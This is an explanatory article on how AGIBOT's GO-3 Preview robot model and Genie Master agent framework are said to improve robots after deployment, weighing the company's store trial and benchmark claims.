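# How robots running AGIBOT's GO-3 Preview learn from their mistakes after deployment

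## AGIBOT, its October 2026 releases and the terms needed

GO-3 Preview is a robot foundation model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. The Shanghai company AGIBOT released it on 29 October 2026 as part of a system that is supposed to let robots keep improving where they work. A launch-day article on the Chinese portal NetEase, 网易's *刚刚，国产模型拿下三大榜单第一！年底全面开源* (2026), says that most robots on the market are at their cleverest on the day they leave the factory. AGIBOT's main evidence is a robot in a Shanghai convenience store that, by the company's count, went from completing 28.6% of its task workflows on the first day to 85.7% by the fifth. Most of the figures about the system come from AGIBOT.

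### The company and the robot

AGIBOT (智元, or Zhiyuan, in Chinese) makes robots and the models that control them. On its online store, the company gives its founding date as February 2023. In its profile for the trade fair IFA Berlin, it calls itself an "Embodied AI foundation model company". Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical body. AGIBOT's products include humanoid robots, four-legged robots and commercial cleaning machines. It announced its 15,000th robot in June 2026 and has since delivered its 20,000th.

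The robot in the store is a G2, which moves on a wheeled chassis and works with its arms. In the user manual, AGIBOT (2026) describes it as a general-purpose humanoid for industry, commerce, entertainment and research. Since March 2026, G2s have been loading and unloading tablet computers at test stations in a factory of the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, according to *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”* (张, 2026), a report on a forum that AGIBOT held on the afternoon of the GO-3 launch. Other G2s work in chip packaging, metro security checks, retail warehouses and pallet stacking.

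At that forum, AGIBOT co-founder Yao Maoqing argued that a demonstration tests the upper limit of a single skill, while productive work tests the lower limit of the whole system. He wanted robots that get better the more a customer uses them. Moving a robot to a new customer still takes engineering. Wang Kuan, who is responsible for deployment solutions in AGIBOT's Genie division, said a new workstation can require further model training, new position settings, connections to the customer's machines and sometimes adapted fixtures, even when the company has already automated a similar one. A factory can at least keep conditions at the workstation constant afterwards. In a convenience store, the products, packaging and light all change, and the G2 there has to pack hot food, fetch goods and restock.

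### From a camera image to a moving arm

Suppose a G2 is standing in front of a shelf and is told to fetch a bottle of green tea. The model receives the instruction and the current camera images, and outputs the next short stretch of motion, for instance a series of target angles for the joints of one arm. Motors carry out that motion, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats until the gripper has closed on the bottle and lifted it clear of the items around it. The model learned how to locate the bottle and how wide to open the gripper in training, not from hand-written rules, and what it learned is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The action policy is the part of the system that maps what the robot senses to its next movements.

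An embodied foundation model is a large model of this kind trained on many different robot tasks, so one model can fetch bottles, fold cloth and plug in cables. Two types are common. In the glossary to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained to connect images with text, which developers then adapt to produce actions. A world-action model starts from a network that has learned from video or from simulating the world, and it represents or predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. AGIBOT calls GO-3 Preview's design a World Reasoning Action Model because it combines understanding the task, predicting the future and generating the action.

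A robot can fail to grasp an object even when its model predicts the right movement. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), about AGIBOT's first model in the series, reports that differences in controllers and software could put a gripper off by 1 to 10 millimetres when it repeated a recorded movement. In its example, a robot picking a screw off the top of a water bottle can drop it because of an error that size. A wrong coordinate frame or a small hardware fault can make a robot with an accurate model fail completely. So when a robot in a store fails, training the model further may not fix the fault.

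### Training before and after the robot starts work

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. The model learns from many varied recordings, each pairing what the robot's cameras saw with how the robot moved. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Team AgiBot-World, 2025) describes the dataset assembled for GO-1, which has more than a million such recordings covering 217 tasks in five kinds of setting. For the new generation, AGIBOT built another dataset of physical-robot recordings, AGIBOT WORLD 2026, which 网易 reports is also in the millions. After this stage, the model can attempt tasks that nobody specifically taught it. An attempt is called zero-shot if the engineers haven't trained or tuned the model on that task, such as fetching the green tea.

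Post-training comes next, before deployment, and makes the model more reliable at chosen tasks. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which human operators perform a task by remote control and the model learns to copy them. A small number of demonstrations can be enough because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pre-training. The GO-1 team needed fewer than 200 to teach the model to fold cloth on robot bodies it had never controlled.

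But a model that copies demonstrations also learns whatever is wrong with them. OpenDriveLab described recordings of a robot scanning goods at a supermarket checkout that looked successful but began with frames in which the arm was still. The model learned from these frames to stay still, so it got stuck at the start of the task. The camera image after one item had been scanned also looked identical to the image after the next, so the model could not determine which items it had already scanned. This second problem is a good reason to keep a record of progress outside the action policy.

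Reinforcement learning uses rollouts, which are recorded attempts in which the robot acts on its own, whether it succeeds or fails. The training procedure scores what happened and adjusts the weights so that actions that led to success become more likely. If the gripper knocks over the neighbouring bottle while reaching for the green tea, that approach should become rarer.

Attempts are hard to score because a bare "failed" at the end of two minutes gives little indication of which movement caused the failure. In August 2026 AGIBOT published a dataset to help with this problem, covering 14 kinds of task such as plugging in a network cable and opening a door with a key. According to 紫牛新闻's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD 2026第三期* (2026), it combines expert demonstrations and rollouts with recordings of human takeover, in which a person steps in after the robot has gone wrong. The takeover recordings include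 the robot's behaviour before the intervention, the moment the person took control, and the correction. Labels mark progress, errors, successes and disturbances along the way. Researchers can use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that scores an attempt while it is still under way.

Nearly all the numbers in this field also come from rollouts, since a success rate is the share of attempts that reached the goal. These rates are noisy. The GO-1 team found that the same model could score differently in the morning and the afternoon because the light had changed or someone had nudged an object, so it began placing fruit with rulers under controlled lamps. A working shop can't take most of these precautions. The team pointed out that without them, a comparison means very little when the noise is 5% and the improvement is 2%.

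Post-deployment learning is any change in the robot's behaviour that comes from its own experience where it works. One way is to retrain the action policy on what the robot recorded there. The other is to leave the weights alone and change the harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and rules around the model. If the shop moves its green tea to the bottom shelf, a note in the robot's memory can send it to the right place the next day, but a note helps much less if the gripper closes a moment too early.

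In an otherwise very favorable article about the launch, 网易 wrote that, in the field as a whole, learning after deployment now works on physical robots but still depends on human intervention.

### GO-3 Preview, Genie Evolver and Genie Master

AGIBOT has a separate product for each of these stages, though news reports tend to treat them as one. 张 reports how Ren Guanghui, a vice-president of AGIBOT's embodied research centre, distinguished them at the forum. GO-3 Preview is the model, which provides the general ability to handle objects. Genie Evolver, the post-training system, combines training in simulation and in the physical world to make tasks more reliable before deployment. Genie Master is an agent framework, software built around the model that runs while the robot is at work. It organises long tasks, tracks progress, checks results and resumes interrupted jobs where they stopped.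 It also handles learning after deployment.

In the green tea example, GO-3 Preview moves the arm. Genie Master determines that the tea is the next item on the order, checks that the robot has it, and records what happened for later use. If Genie Evolver trained this task, it did so before the robot arrived.

Some of the confusion starts with the way the launch presented GO-3 Preview. 网易 introduced it as a model that scales across pre-training, post-training and the period after deployment, which makes it sound as though the model does all the learning itself. A shorter notice, *智元GO-3 Preview与Genie Master计划全面开源* (路, 2026), described it in nearly the same way. But the robot in the convenience store was running Genie Master, and Ren presented the rise to 85.7% under that heading. A robot can do better on the fifth day because its model has changed, or because the software around an unchanged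 model has accumulated useful notes, and a higher success rate alone doesn't show which one happened.

The close release dates add to the confusion. AGIBOT launched Genie Master on 27 October with the slogan that robots would unlock new skills while on the job, according to 第一财经's *智元发布具身Agent框架 Genie Master* (2026). Yao released GO-3 Preview two days later at the company's Innovation Day, according to 东方财富网's *智元发布最新具身基座模型GO-3 Preview 将于2026年底开源* (2026). He presented Genie Master again there, as the first real-world validation of what AGIBOT calls Physical RSI (physical recursive self-improvement). He also announced a 24-hour livestream from a Shanghai convenience store, a public trial that took place on 2 and 3 November. The headline of the company's English press release that day was about Worken, a proposed measure of productive robot work (AGIBOT, 2026), and English coverage of GO-3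 Preview dates from early November.

### What GO-1 and GO-2 had already promised

Since the first model in the series, AGIBOT has advertised robots that keep improving. GO-1 came out on 10 March 2025, and the launch announcement in The Manila Times (2025) listed "continuous self-evolution" among its advantages, along with learning from videos of people and adapting to different robot bodies. GO-2 followed on 9 April 2026 (CnTechPost, *Agibot unveils GO-2 model to bridge AI reasoning and robotic action*, 2026). It introduced a planning step in which the model lays out a rough sequence of intended movements. A faster module then follows the sequence and corrects for disturbances.

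GO-2 relied on infrastructure to improve after launch. AGIBOT's *The Unity of Reasoning and Action* describes collecting data from fleets of robots, training on it in the cloud and continuing post-training in real workplaces. Together, these would make GO-2 a "continuously evolving embodied system". The company claimed success rates two to four times higher with less than half the data, but the announcement gives neither the tasks nor the starting rates. A doubling could therefore mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 45% to 90%.

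The launch of GO-3 Preview made the promise of learning after deployment more specific. There is now named software for learning on site, a way for robots to improve without retraining the model, and a daily success rate from a working shop, which is concrete enough to debate.

### What AGIBOT has opened to outsiders

Yao said on 29 October that AGIBOT planned to open-source GO-3 Preview and Genie Master in full by the end of 2026. 中财网's *智元GO-3模型发布 机器人商业化加速落地* (2026), dated 5 November, still gave the end of the year as the target for the model. The promise, as 路 reported it, does not mention Genie Evolver or specify whether "in full" covers the training code and data as well as the weights.

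AGIBOT's GO-1 team released that model openly on 19 September 2025, six months after its launch, with a frank account of what had gone wrong during development. To keep to the new schedule, AGIBOT would have to do the same for GO-3 Preview in about two months. With the weights, other laboratories could test the base model themselves. To check the store result, they would also need Genie Master and the records of what the robot did on each of the five days.

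## How a failure in the store changes what the robot does next

The G2's jobs in the Shanghai store included hanging goods on small shelf hooks. On one shelf, a price label covered part of the hook, and the robot's first attempt missed. According to 网易's *Physical RSI第一站！便利店打工“人”自己进化，物理AI飞轮启动了* (2026), an article by the technology outlet QbitAI, an engineer would normally then look for the cause, adjust the program, add training data and have the robot practise again. Genie Master gives part of that work to an agent, a program that reasons in language and acts by calling tools.

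In this case, the agent reviewed the record of the robot's actions. It found that the head camera's resolution was too low to show such a small hook clearly, and that the label made this worse. It changed the procedure so that the robot now moves its left hand close to the hook and uses the camera on that wrist to get a close-up. Once the close-up has confirmed the position, the right hand hangs the item. The agent stored this method for the next time the robot uses a similar hook.

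The robot's success rate on the small hook had been low, and the fix was to get a better picture before moving the right arm. The robot may not have needed any new movement for this.

### Finding the fault and practising in quiet hours

The process starts when the robot's work reveals what AGIBOT calls a capability gap. According to 网易, the signs of a gap are that a task keeps failing, its execution is unstable, or it takes too long. Slowness matters in a shop even if the robot succeeds. In Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026), AGIBOT vice-president Ren Guanghui points out that restocking can block a pickup spot and cleaning can clog an aisle, so one delay pushes back a series of deliveries. AGIBOT has not said how many failures or how much lost time triggers the process.

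Then the agent has to find the cause. A miss at a shelf hook could mean that the label hid the hook, the arm stopped a few millimetres short, or the item swung in the gripper. A close-up helps a lot if the label hid the hook, but it does little about a swinging item. To distinguish these cases, the agent needs the images from just before the miss, the position of the arm and the instruction the robot was following. 物理Ai社 (2026), in *RSI 是一个好概念，但有些实话还是要说*, describes a similar effort to automate this step at 欧拉万象, a company developing home robots. When its robot picks up a shoe but fails to put it in the rack, the software tries to work out from the observations and the result whether the fault lies in spatial judgement, the mobile base or the arms. An algorithm engineer used to do this by hand.

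Once the agent has identified a cause for the failure, it practises during the store's idle time. It chooses the task and how to practise it, judges whether the result is good enough, and organises recovery and another try when something goes wrong.

Practice in a shop is far slower than practice in a simulator. 机器之心's *具身RSI的真假之争* (2026) compares some simulated robot agents to video-game players who can reload a saved game without limit. These agents explore a task in advance, reset the scene repeatedly, and edit the script of movements until they find a better one. At a real shelf, someone or something has to take the item off the hook before the next attempt, and a dropped item stays on the floor. AGIBOT co-founder Yao Maoqing warned in July 2026 that real-world trial and error is expensive and slow, and that a single failure can mean losing parts or even the whole robot (董, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*).

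Suppose an attempt and the reset after it take two minutes, so the robot can make 30 attempts in a quiet hour. If 15 of them succeed, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. An hour of practice is therefore enough to confirm a fix that takes a task from rarely working to nearly always working, but not an improvement of a few percentage points. AGIBOT has not reported how long the sessions in the store lasted, how many attempts the robot made or who reset the shelf.

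The agent also has to judge whether an attempt worked. Ren told 物理Ai社 that after the robot hangs an item, the system must check whether the item is secure and, if the attempt failed, whether the robot can withdraw safely. An image of the item touching the hook isn't enough to tell whether it is secure, because the item may fall when the gripper opens. The agent that proposed the method also assesses the results, so it could mistake a failure for a success and store the wrong lesson.

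AGIBOT says the robot does all this without human demonstrations or debugging, and IT之家, a Chinese technology site, repeated the company's phrase "no human in the loop" on launch day. The company's earlier work relied much more on people. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Ren and Yao, presented a training method called "rewind-and-refine" guidance, in which the robot goes back to a point before its mistake and a person demonstrates a better continuation. If Genie Master can do without that person, it removes a large cost. But AGIBOT's claim is about teaching and debugging, so people may still have had to touch the robot. Ren listed how often people took over among the measures his team tracked in the later public trial in the store.

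### The Embodied Execution Protocol

The agent that found a better way to hang the goods can't move an arm by itself. It works in language and takes time over each step, while the action policy has to keep producing motion from the latest camera images. The action policy has no access to past failures unless other software supplies them. AGIBOT connects the two through the Embodied Execution Protocol (EEP), a common interface with four parts. The company has not published the messages that pass through EEP, so the shelf-hook entries in this table are illustrative.

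| Interface | What passes through it | Possible content at the shelf hook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The abilities that the agent can call on at the moment | Look with the left wrist camera; hang an item with the right hand |
| Guidance | Spatial hints, references to objects and detailed wording, from the agent to the action policy | The position of the hook behind the price label |
| Feedback | Observations, the physical result and the status of the subtask, from the robot to the agent | The item is hanging, or the hand missed the hook |
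| Continuity | Task progress, the division of work among robots and the point where a job stopped | Three of eight items are up; a customer's order has interrupted the job |

Without the capability interface, the agent could plan steps that the robot can't carry out. A language model trained on plenty of text about shops might well propose holding the price label aside with a finger, even if the robot's gripper can't do that. The list of capabilities also has to be current, because a G2 with a broken wrist camera can't use the new hook method.

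Lessons affect the arm's movements through the guidance given to the policy. "Hang the item on the hook" is too vague if the policy can't locate the hook. A marked position or a more exact description can help, but only if the policy responds to such hints. A policy trained only on short commands may not respond to them. GO-3 Preview was presumably trained to use this kind of guidance, though AGIBOT has not described how.

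Feedback lets the agent revise its guidance during the task, but by the time the agent has processed an image, the arm has moved. AGIBOT pairs the EEP with a technique called temporal alignment, which presumably deals with this delay, but 网易 gives little more than the name. Feedback is just as important for learning afterwards. If the log pairs each hint with its physical result, the agent can compare attempts with and without a close-up.

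The continuity interface deals more with progress across jobs than with any single movement. The Genie Master team has put fetching, restocking, cleaning, fault recovery and cooperation between robots into one workflow, so the system has to track which robot is waiting for which and where to resume after an interruption. Without that record, a restocking robot that breaks off to serve a customer might start the shelf over, and the agent could treat an interrupted job as a failed one.

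Two research systems from August 2026 have comparable interfaces. In *ETA* (2026), short for Embodied Task Agent, a planner chooses one tool call, an interface controls the execution, and the planner receives the result and a fresh observation before it chooses again. An open-source version is available. *HODAgent* (2026) uses a common interface to run the same agent in simulation and on a Unitree G1, another company's humanoid robot. It enforces the robot's safety limits below the agent, so a bad plan can't override them. That seems the right place for them, particularly if a robot practises unsupervised. AGIBOT has not said where Genie Master enforces safety limits.

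### Harness RSI: learning through notes

AGIBOT has two ways to keep what the robot learns. According to NetEase, the shelf-hook fix uses the one called Harness RSI, which revises the prompts, memory and rules in the harness but not the model's weights or the existing tool interfaces.

The robot records successes and failures as it works. Once a day, a separate review turns these records into entries in long-term memory; 紫牛新闻 reports that the review takes place after the working day. QbitAI's writer compares the result to a pupil's notebook of past mistakes. The entries cover better guidance for the action policy, criteria for deciding whether a task is complete, ways to recover from faults and rules for working together. The system later loads them step by step, as the task and the place require.

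For the hook, Harness RSI saves the order of actions, with the close-up first. A useful entry also needs a condition for when to apply it. If the entry covers every hook in the shop, the robot wastes time taking close-ups of hooks that its head camera already shows clearly, but if it covers only that one shelf, the robot will miss the next hook with the same problem. One failure isn't enough to show how broad the rule should be, which is a good reason to review a day's attempts together. AGIBOT has not published an entry from the robot's memory, so it is unclear how the system sets this condition.

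A little notation makes the difference between the routes exact. The action policy can be written as

a = π_θ(o, g)

where a is the next stretch of movement, o is what the robot currently observes, g is the agent's guidance and θ stands for the weights. Harness RSI changes g and leaves θ alone. At the shelf hook it also changes o, because moving the left hand gives the robot a different image to act on. The limit is that Harness RSI can only draw on movements that the existing weights already produce for some combination of image and guidance.

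*ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), which describes a foundation model for robots, sets out a design similar to AGIBOT's, in which the agent stores its experience outside the model after each rollout. This memory holds task outlines, spatial information, cases of recovery from failure, limits on tool use, and descriptions of reusable skills. The developers say they work this way because such updates are light and need no retraining. Updating after each rollout lets a lesson take effect sooner than AGIBOT's daily review does, but each change is based on less evidence.

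A bad entry could do harm every day until someone removes it. *ETA* therefore calls for an agent to validate each update before it affects later behaviour. The robot could test new entries during Genie Master's idle-time practice, for example by trying the close-up method on a quiet shelf before using it during the lunch rush. AGIBOT has not said whether every new entry has to pass such a test, or how the system finds and removes wrong entries.

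### Policy RSI: retraining the action policy

A written method takes extra work each time the robot uses it. At every hook behind a label, the agent has to load the entry, direct the left arm, interpret the close-up and pass the position on. Robots at work need quick responses and stable movements, which 网易 gives as the reason for the second route, Policy RSI. This route changes the action policy itself. According to 紫牛新闻, the system collects large amounts of data while the robot tries and adjusts, then uses the data to train the action model. The newspaper compares this to learning to ride a bicycle.

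That description fits several different training methods, and AGIBOT appears not to have said which one it uses. The simplest would be to train the policy to copy only the successful attempts, as it would copy human demonstrations, but then the policy would learn nothing from the failures. Alternatively, the system could score each part of an attempt. A robot that misses a hook may have approached it well and gone wrong only in the last two centimetres, and separate scores would allow training to reinforce the approach and discourage the ending. Full reinforcement learning would also have the updated policy make new attempts, score those, and repeat the cycle.

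AGIBOT has not disclosed the reward signal either. At the shelf hook, the simplest reward would be 1 if the item is still hanging after the gripper opens and 0 if it isn't. A more detailed reward would give partial credit for moving the item closer to the hook. The labels in AGIBOT's August 2026 dataset, as 紫牛新闻 described them, would support such detailed rewards, but the company has not said that Policy RSI uses them. Also using human corrections like those in the dataset would be hard to reconcile with "no human in the loop".

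Ren told 物理Ai社 that a round of Policy RSI usually takes a few days, depending on how much data has accumulated and when training is scheduled. Recordings from AGIBOT's 24-hour livestream take longer. The company selects them, removes identifying details and checks their quality, and they normally contribute to later versions of the policy within one to two weeks. Ren did not say how much of that preparation people do by hand, so engineers may well still choose what the robot learns from, even if it practises alone.

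Do the updates reach other robots? Ren's reference to later "versions" of the policy suggests that AGIBOT trains centrally and could install the result on many machines. 第一财经 also reports the company's hope that improvement after deployment will make it easier to copy a robot's work to other settings. The means to do this may already exist. Four days before launching Genie Master, AGIBOT released Genie Studio 2.0, a platform that covers data collection, training, testing and the management of robot fleets, according to 钛媒体's *智元发布具身智能作业平台Genie Studio 2.0*. But the company has not said whether Genie Master sends its updates through that platform, or whether a policy trained on one store's recordings goes to robots elsewhere. Nor has it said whether robots share their written notes. (The collective training on about 100 robots belongs to Genie Evolver and comes before deployment.)

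At AGIBOT's forum on 29 October, Ren reported that this kind of continued training after deployment did 17.7% better than supervised fine-tuning alone on some of the harder tasks. 张's report of the talk doesn't include the tasks or the starting rates.

### What notes can fix and what needs retraining

Discussing the shelf hook, Ren said that if the same kind of problem keeps coming back, AGIBOT either adjusts the rules for observation or adds training for the movement. The rule about the close-up is already in the notes, but the recordings behind it also contain wrist-camera images, the right arm's movements, and the outcome of each attempt. Policy RSI could use these recordings to train the robot to line an item up with the hook in a close-up, or to correct its aim when the item swings. With enough examples, the policy might also start bringing the left wrist forward without prompting from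 the agent.

The robot probably couldn't learn to do without the close-up altogether, because training doesn't add detail to the head camera's image. A retrained policy could learn that hooks usually sit a certain distance behind their labels and aim for that spot, but it would miss on shelves with a different layout.

Gentle handling is a better case for retraining. Ren's example in Gasgoo is a sponge cake that the robot has to pick up with tongs, which means controlling how far they open, where they touch the cake and how hard they press. The agent can write "grip more gently" in its notes, but the action policy has to turn those words into force, and if it does this badly, better wording will help only so much. Retraining would be excessive for the green tea that has moved to another shelf, where a one-line note is enough. Neither retraining nor a note will repair a worn gripper, though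 a note might get the robot to use its other arm in the meantime.

Harness RSI is much the faster route for putting lessons into use. Ren said that lessons from one day's review are used the next day and take almost no training resources. During the task itself, though, a movement built into the policy may be faster, because it can run without the agent first consulting its memory.

Notes are also easier to undo than changes to the weights. If the close-up rule causes trouble, an engineer can delete it and leave the rest of the memory alone. With Policy RSI, the engineer can go back to an earlier version of the weights, if AGIBOT has kept one, but this also removes everything else the robot learned in the same round. All the robot's skills may also share those weights, so practice with hooks could make it worse at packing hot food. A careful developer would test each new version on the old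 tasks before installing it. AGIBOT has not said which tests a new policy has to pass.

The notes are also useful because people can read them. A shop manager with no training in robotics could read the hook entry and object that following it will block the aisle. Nobody can check a change to millions of weights that way, so engineers have to compare the robot's behaviour before and after. But a readable explanation can still be wrong. Perhaps the new method works mainly because the robot now pauses before moving its right arm, and the close-up adds little. To find out, AGIBOT would have to test the pause without the close-up.

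By the fifth day in the store, Harness RSI could have gone through four daily reviews, while Policy RSI would have had time for perhaps one round of training. The notes are therefore more likely than the training to have produced most of the rise in the store's success rate over those five days, but AGIBOT has not published how much each route contributed.

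## Tests of the base model before deployment

Harness RSI can only use movements that GO-3 Preview's weights already produce, so the robot's notes are more useful if the base model is good. AGIBOT's evidence for the base model is its own experiments with more data and a larger model, and first place on three leaderboards.

### From the camera image to a predicted view and a movement

GO-3 Preview's World Reasoning Action Model (WRAM) predicts both what the robot will see next and how it should move. NetEase (网易) lists three parts, abbreviated CoAE, SVP and KASO.

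CoAE is the visual encoder. It compresses the camera images into a set of numbers that the model uses for both prediction and movement. An encoder that has learned to match pictures with captions will register a bottle of green tea on a shelf, but it may discard a two-centimetre shift to the left because the caption would be the same. The robot needs that detail to position its gripper. AGIBOT built CoAE for control, so it extracts the position and shape of objects and how they relate to one another.

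SVP predicts the complete future view in one step. Writers expand the acronym differently, but the Chinese launch coverage calls it 单步视觉规划器, or "single-step visual planner". Many video generators start from random noise and refine the picture over a series of passes, while the robot has to either wait or act on an old prediction. A single pass avoids most of this delay, but the result can be vague. If a nudged bottle might fall left or right, a single-pass network may produce a blurred average of the two.

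KASO, short in the Chinese coverage for "knowledge-aligned selective optimisation", is used only during training. It selects the possible futures that are consistent with the action the robot took. If a recording shows the gripper closing on the green tea and lifting it, a picture in which the neighbouring bottle rises instead looks plausible but doesn't follow from that movement. A model trained on such pictures would learn the wrong connection between what the arm does and what the cameras then show.

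With o for what the robot observes and g for the instruction or guidance, as before, the model at work can be sketched as

z = E(o), f = S(z, g), a = π(z, f, g)

where E is CoAE, S is SVP, f is the predicted view and a is the next stretch of movement. KASO is missing from the sketch because it only affects how the weights are trained. The sketch also assumes that the part generating the movement uses the predicted view. This fits AGIBOT's order of understanding, predicting and acting, but the company may have connected the parts differently.

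According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, world-action models, the wider family that WRAM resembles, should need less data to reach a given ability, cope better with unfamiliar conditions and adapt to a new robot with few demonstrations. NVIDIA develops such a model itself, and independent results from July 2026 were less favourable. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 30 models on simulated tasks. The best one with "WAM" in its name had a success rate of 3.83%, while the overall leader, a vision-language-action model, reached 8.80%. The models also differed in size and earlier training, so this comparison doesn't settle whether prediction helps either. To show that it helps in WRAM, AGIBOT would have to compare WRAM with a model of the same size, trained on the same data without the prediction step.

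### More data and a larger model

AGIBOT presented two scaling experiments at its forum on 29 October. 张 reports that both measured the average zero-shot success rate over 100 tasks in 20 types of skill. More training data raised the rate from 13.4% to 56.4%, halving the failures. A larger model raised it from 56.2% to 73.2%, cutting failures by about two fifths.

The success rate at the start of the second experiment is only 0.2 points away from the rate at the end of the first. The model trained on the most data in the first experiment was probably used as the small model in the second, with the 0.2-point difference being noise. If so, the two steps together raised the success rate from 13.4% to 73.2%, which would be a very large improvement for tasks the robot had not practised.

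张's report concludes that progress in physical intelligence is beginning to follow a verifiable scaling law, a regular relation between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. But it gives no data volumes or model sizes, and without them nobody can check the relation. Suppose the failure rate F falls with the amount of data D as

F = c · D^(−α)

where c and α are constants. If AGIBOT's largest dataset was ten times the size of its smallest, α is about 0.30, and another tenfold increase would bring the success rate to 78%. If it was a hundred times the size, α is about 0.15, and the same increase would bring only 69%. For a company deciding how much more data to collect, that is a big difference. Two end points also can't show whether the formula is right in the first place.

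The report doesn't give the number of attempts either, but this matters less. Even with one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, chance could hardly explain a 43-point rise and probably couldn't explain a 17-point one.

张 also doesn't say whether the robots were physical, which matters more. A simulated gripper doesn't wear out, and the light in a simulated shop can stay exactly the same all day. If the 73.2% comes from simulation, a G2 could score much lower at a real shelf.

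"Zero-shot" also covers a wide range of difficulty, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain something very similar to the test task. A robot that has seen thousands of other drawers will find a new one easier to handle than a robot that has never seen a drawer. This is a legitimate benefit of more data, but it means that the robot's starting ability in a shop depends on how closely the shop resembles the recordings.

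Yao Maoqing's July estimate suggests that the 100 tasks were fairly narrow. According to 董, he expected the industry to need about 100 million hours of robot data before robots could follow open-ended instructions out of the box, with a basic success rate of 70% to 80% on common tasks. Three months later, GO-3 Preview was already in that range, at 73.2%. If each recording in AGIBOT WORLD 2026 lasts a minute, which is only a guess, the million or so recordings total about 17,000 hours, one six-thousandth of Yao's figure. GO-3 Preview may have learned from other data too, but hardly enough to close that gap. Yao may have been far too pessimistic, but more likely AGIBOT's test was much easier than what he had in mind.

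A model that succeeds at 73.2% of single tasks in the laboratory can still do badly in a store, where a workflow consists of several tasks in a row. If a workflow has four tasks and each succeeds 73.2% of the time, independently of the others, the whole workflow succeeds 28.7% of the time (0.732⁴). The robot in the Shanghai store completed 28.6% of its workflows on the first day. The match is probably a coincidence, since AGIBOT's test tasks may have been harder or easier than those in the store.

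### The three leaderboards

AGIBOT said at the launch that GO-3 Preview had taken first place on RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum. 路 dates this to the week of 29 October and calls all three evaluations "authoritative". Neither 路 nor 张 gives GO-3 Preview's scores or its lead over the next entry, so readers have to judge the claim by what the leaderboards measure and how other systems have scored.

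**RoboDojo** provides the strongest evidence of these tests because a non-profit foundation, AI MMLab Club, maintains the leaderboard, and its rules keep companies out of the official evaluation. The simulated part has 42 tasks for a pair of robot arms mounted 60 centimetres apart. They test whether a model copes with changed scenes, remembers what it saw earlier, works precisely, completes long sequences and follows unfamiliar instructions. Developers receive 100 demonstrations of each training task for the first four abilities, but none for the eight tasks with unfamiliar instructions. A model makes 50 attempts at each task. Developers normally train it three times from different random starting points, which makes 6,300 attempts in total.

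In July, the leading model succeeded 8.80% of the time and AGIBOT's own GO-1 0.53%. The tasks were feasible, since human experts controlling the same simulated arms through virtual reality succeeded 76.03% of the time. To beat the July leader, GO-3 Preview would have needed more than 16 times GO-1's success rate. A company in Chongqing had taken first place by 25 August, according to 华龙网's *全球机器人“全科考试”放榜* (2026), so the score to beat was probably higher by October.

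Chen and colleagues compared models' performance in a standard scene with their performance after changing the background, light, clutter and objects. The July leader's score, which includes credit for partial progress, fell from 21.98 to 1.57, and GO-1's fell from 3.16 to 0.01. A convenience store is much more like the changed scenes, so GO-3 Preview's separate result for those scenes would be more useful than its overall rank for judging how it might perform in a shop.

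RoboDojo also has 18 tasks on three types of physical robot. π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, led on these tasks in July with a success rate of 12.8%, compared with 100% for human operators. The launch reports don't specify which of RoboDojo's two leaderboards GO-3 Preview topped.

**RoboTwin** tests two-armed manipulation in simulation while systematically varying the scene. Chen and colleagues note that RoboTwin 2.0 adds at most ten distracting objects, while RoboDojo adds up to 25. A first place on RoboTwin shows that the model can coordinate two arms in more than one simulator, but the scenes are less cluttered than a shop shelf.

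**RoboColiseum** is closely tied to AGIBOT. Yao is one of the two corresponding authors of *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the simulator's robots include the G2. *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026) describes 78 simulated tasks in RoboColiseum that cover instruction following, spatial understanding, robustness and general manipulation. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) also has 78 tasks in four categories, and AGIBOT lists Genie Sim as its own simulation platform. A company that helps to build a test knows the simulator better than its competitors do. Yin and colleagues also want test results to guide the choice of training tasks, which is a sensible way to improve a robot. None of this makes the scores wrong, but it makes AGIBOT's first place on RoboColiseum weaker evidence than a first place on RoboDojo.

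The published RoboColiseum results don't include GO-3 Preview. In Yin and colleagues' November table for the four original categories, Prime-0 leads with 77.54 points out of 100, followed by HiDream-O1-Embodied with 76.92. The table shows a selection of 12 models, and its scores may predate GO-3 Preview's entry, so the model's absence doesn't refute AGIBOT's claim. But readers can't use the published results to check it.

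Top rankings on this board also don't last long. HiDream-O1-Embodied led the robustness category in early September with 0.692, or 69.2 points. That score would have ranked fourth in the November table.

A RoboColiseum score is also not a success rate. For tasks with a limit on the number of actions, Yin and colleagues calculate the score of one attempt as

q = (100p + 25c) / 125

where p is the share of the task that the robot completed within the limit, and c is 1 if it finished everything and 0 if it didn't. Suppose fetching a bottle has three equal stages and the robot always drops the bottle in the last one. Its score is 53 out of 100, and no customer ever gets a drink.

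Yin and colleagues compared simulated and physical scores for 22 combinations of robot and task and found a correlation of 0.9686. Tasks with high scores in simulation also had high scores on the physical robots. The simulator could still greatly overestimate performance, because adding 20 points to every score wouldn't change the correlation. The comparison also doesn't establish that the model ranked first in simulation would be first on physical robots.

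RoboColiseum's second season is closer to shop work because its whole-body tasks require the robot to drive, carry things and place them on shelves. The highest score for these tasks was 18.96. GO-3 Preview was not among the 11 entries on the public board.

### GO-3 Preview, Auriga and the lead on RoboDojo

On 29 October, 网易 wrote that GO-3 Preview had beaten GPT-6 Astra and other general-purpose models on RoboDojo. Three days later, 机器之心 wrote that the same benchmark was led by Auriga, a harness from the Chinese company 星衍智能 that runs GPT-6 Astra. The language model makes the decisions, while the harness measures where objects are in three dimensions, previews each planned movement and stops the arms if they deviate too far from the plan.

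Auriga's reported success rate over the 42 tasks and 6,300 attempts was 57.74%. Its reported score, which also counts partial progress, was 64.00. The table compares these figures with the July results and AGIBOT's claim.

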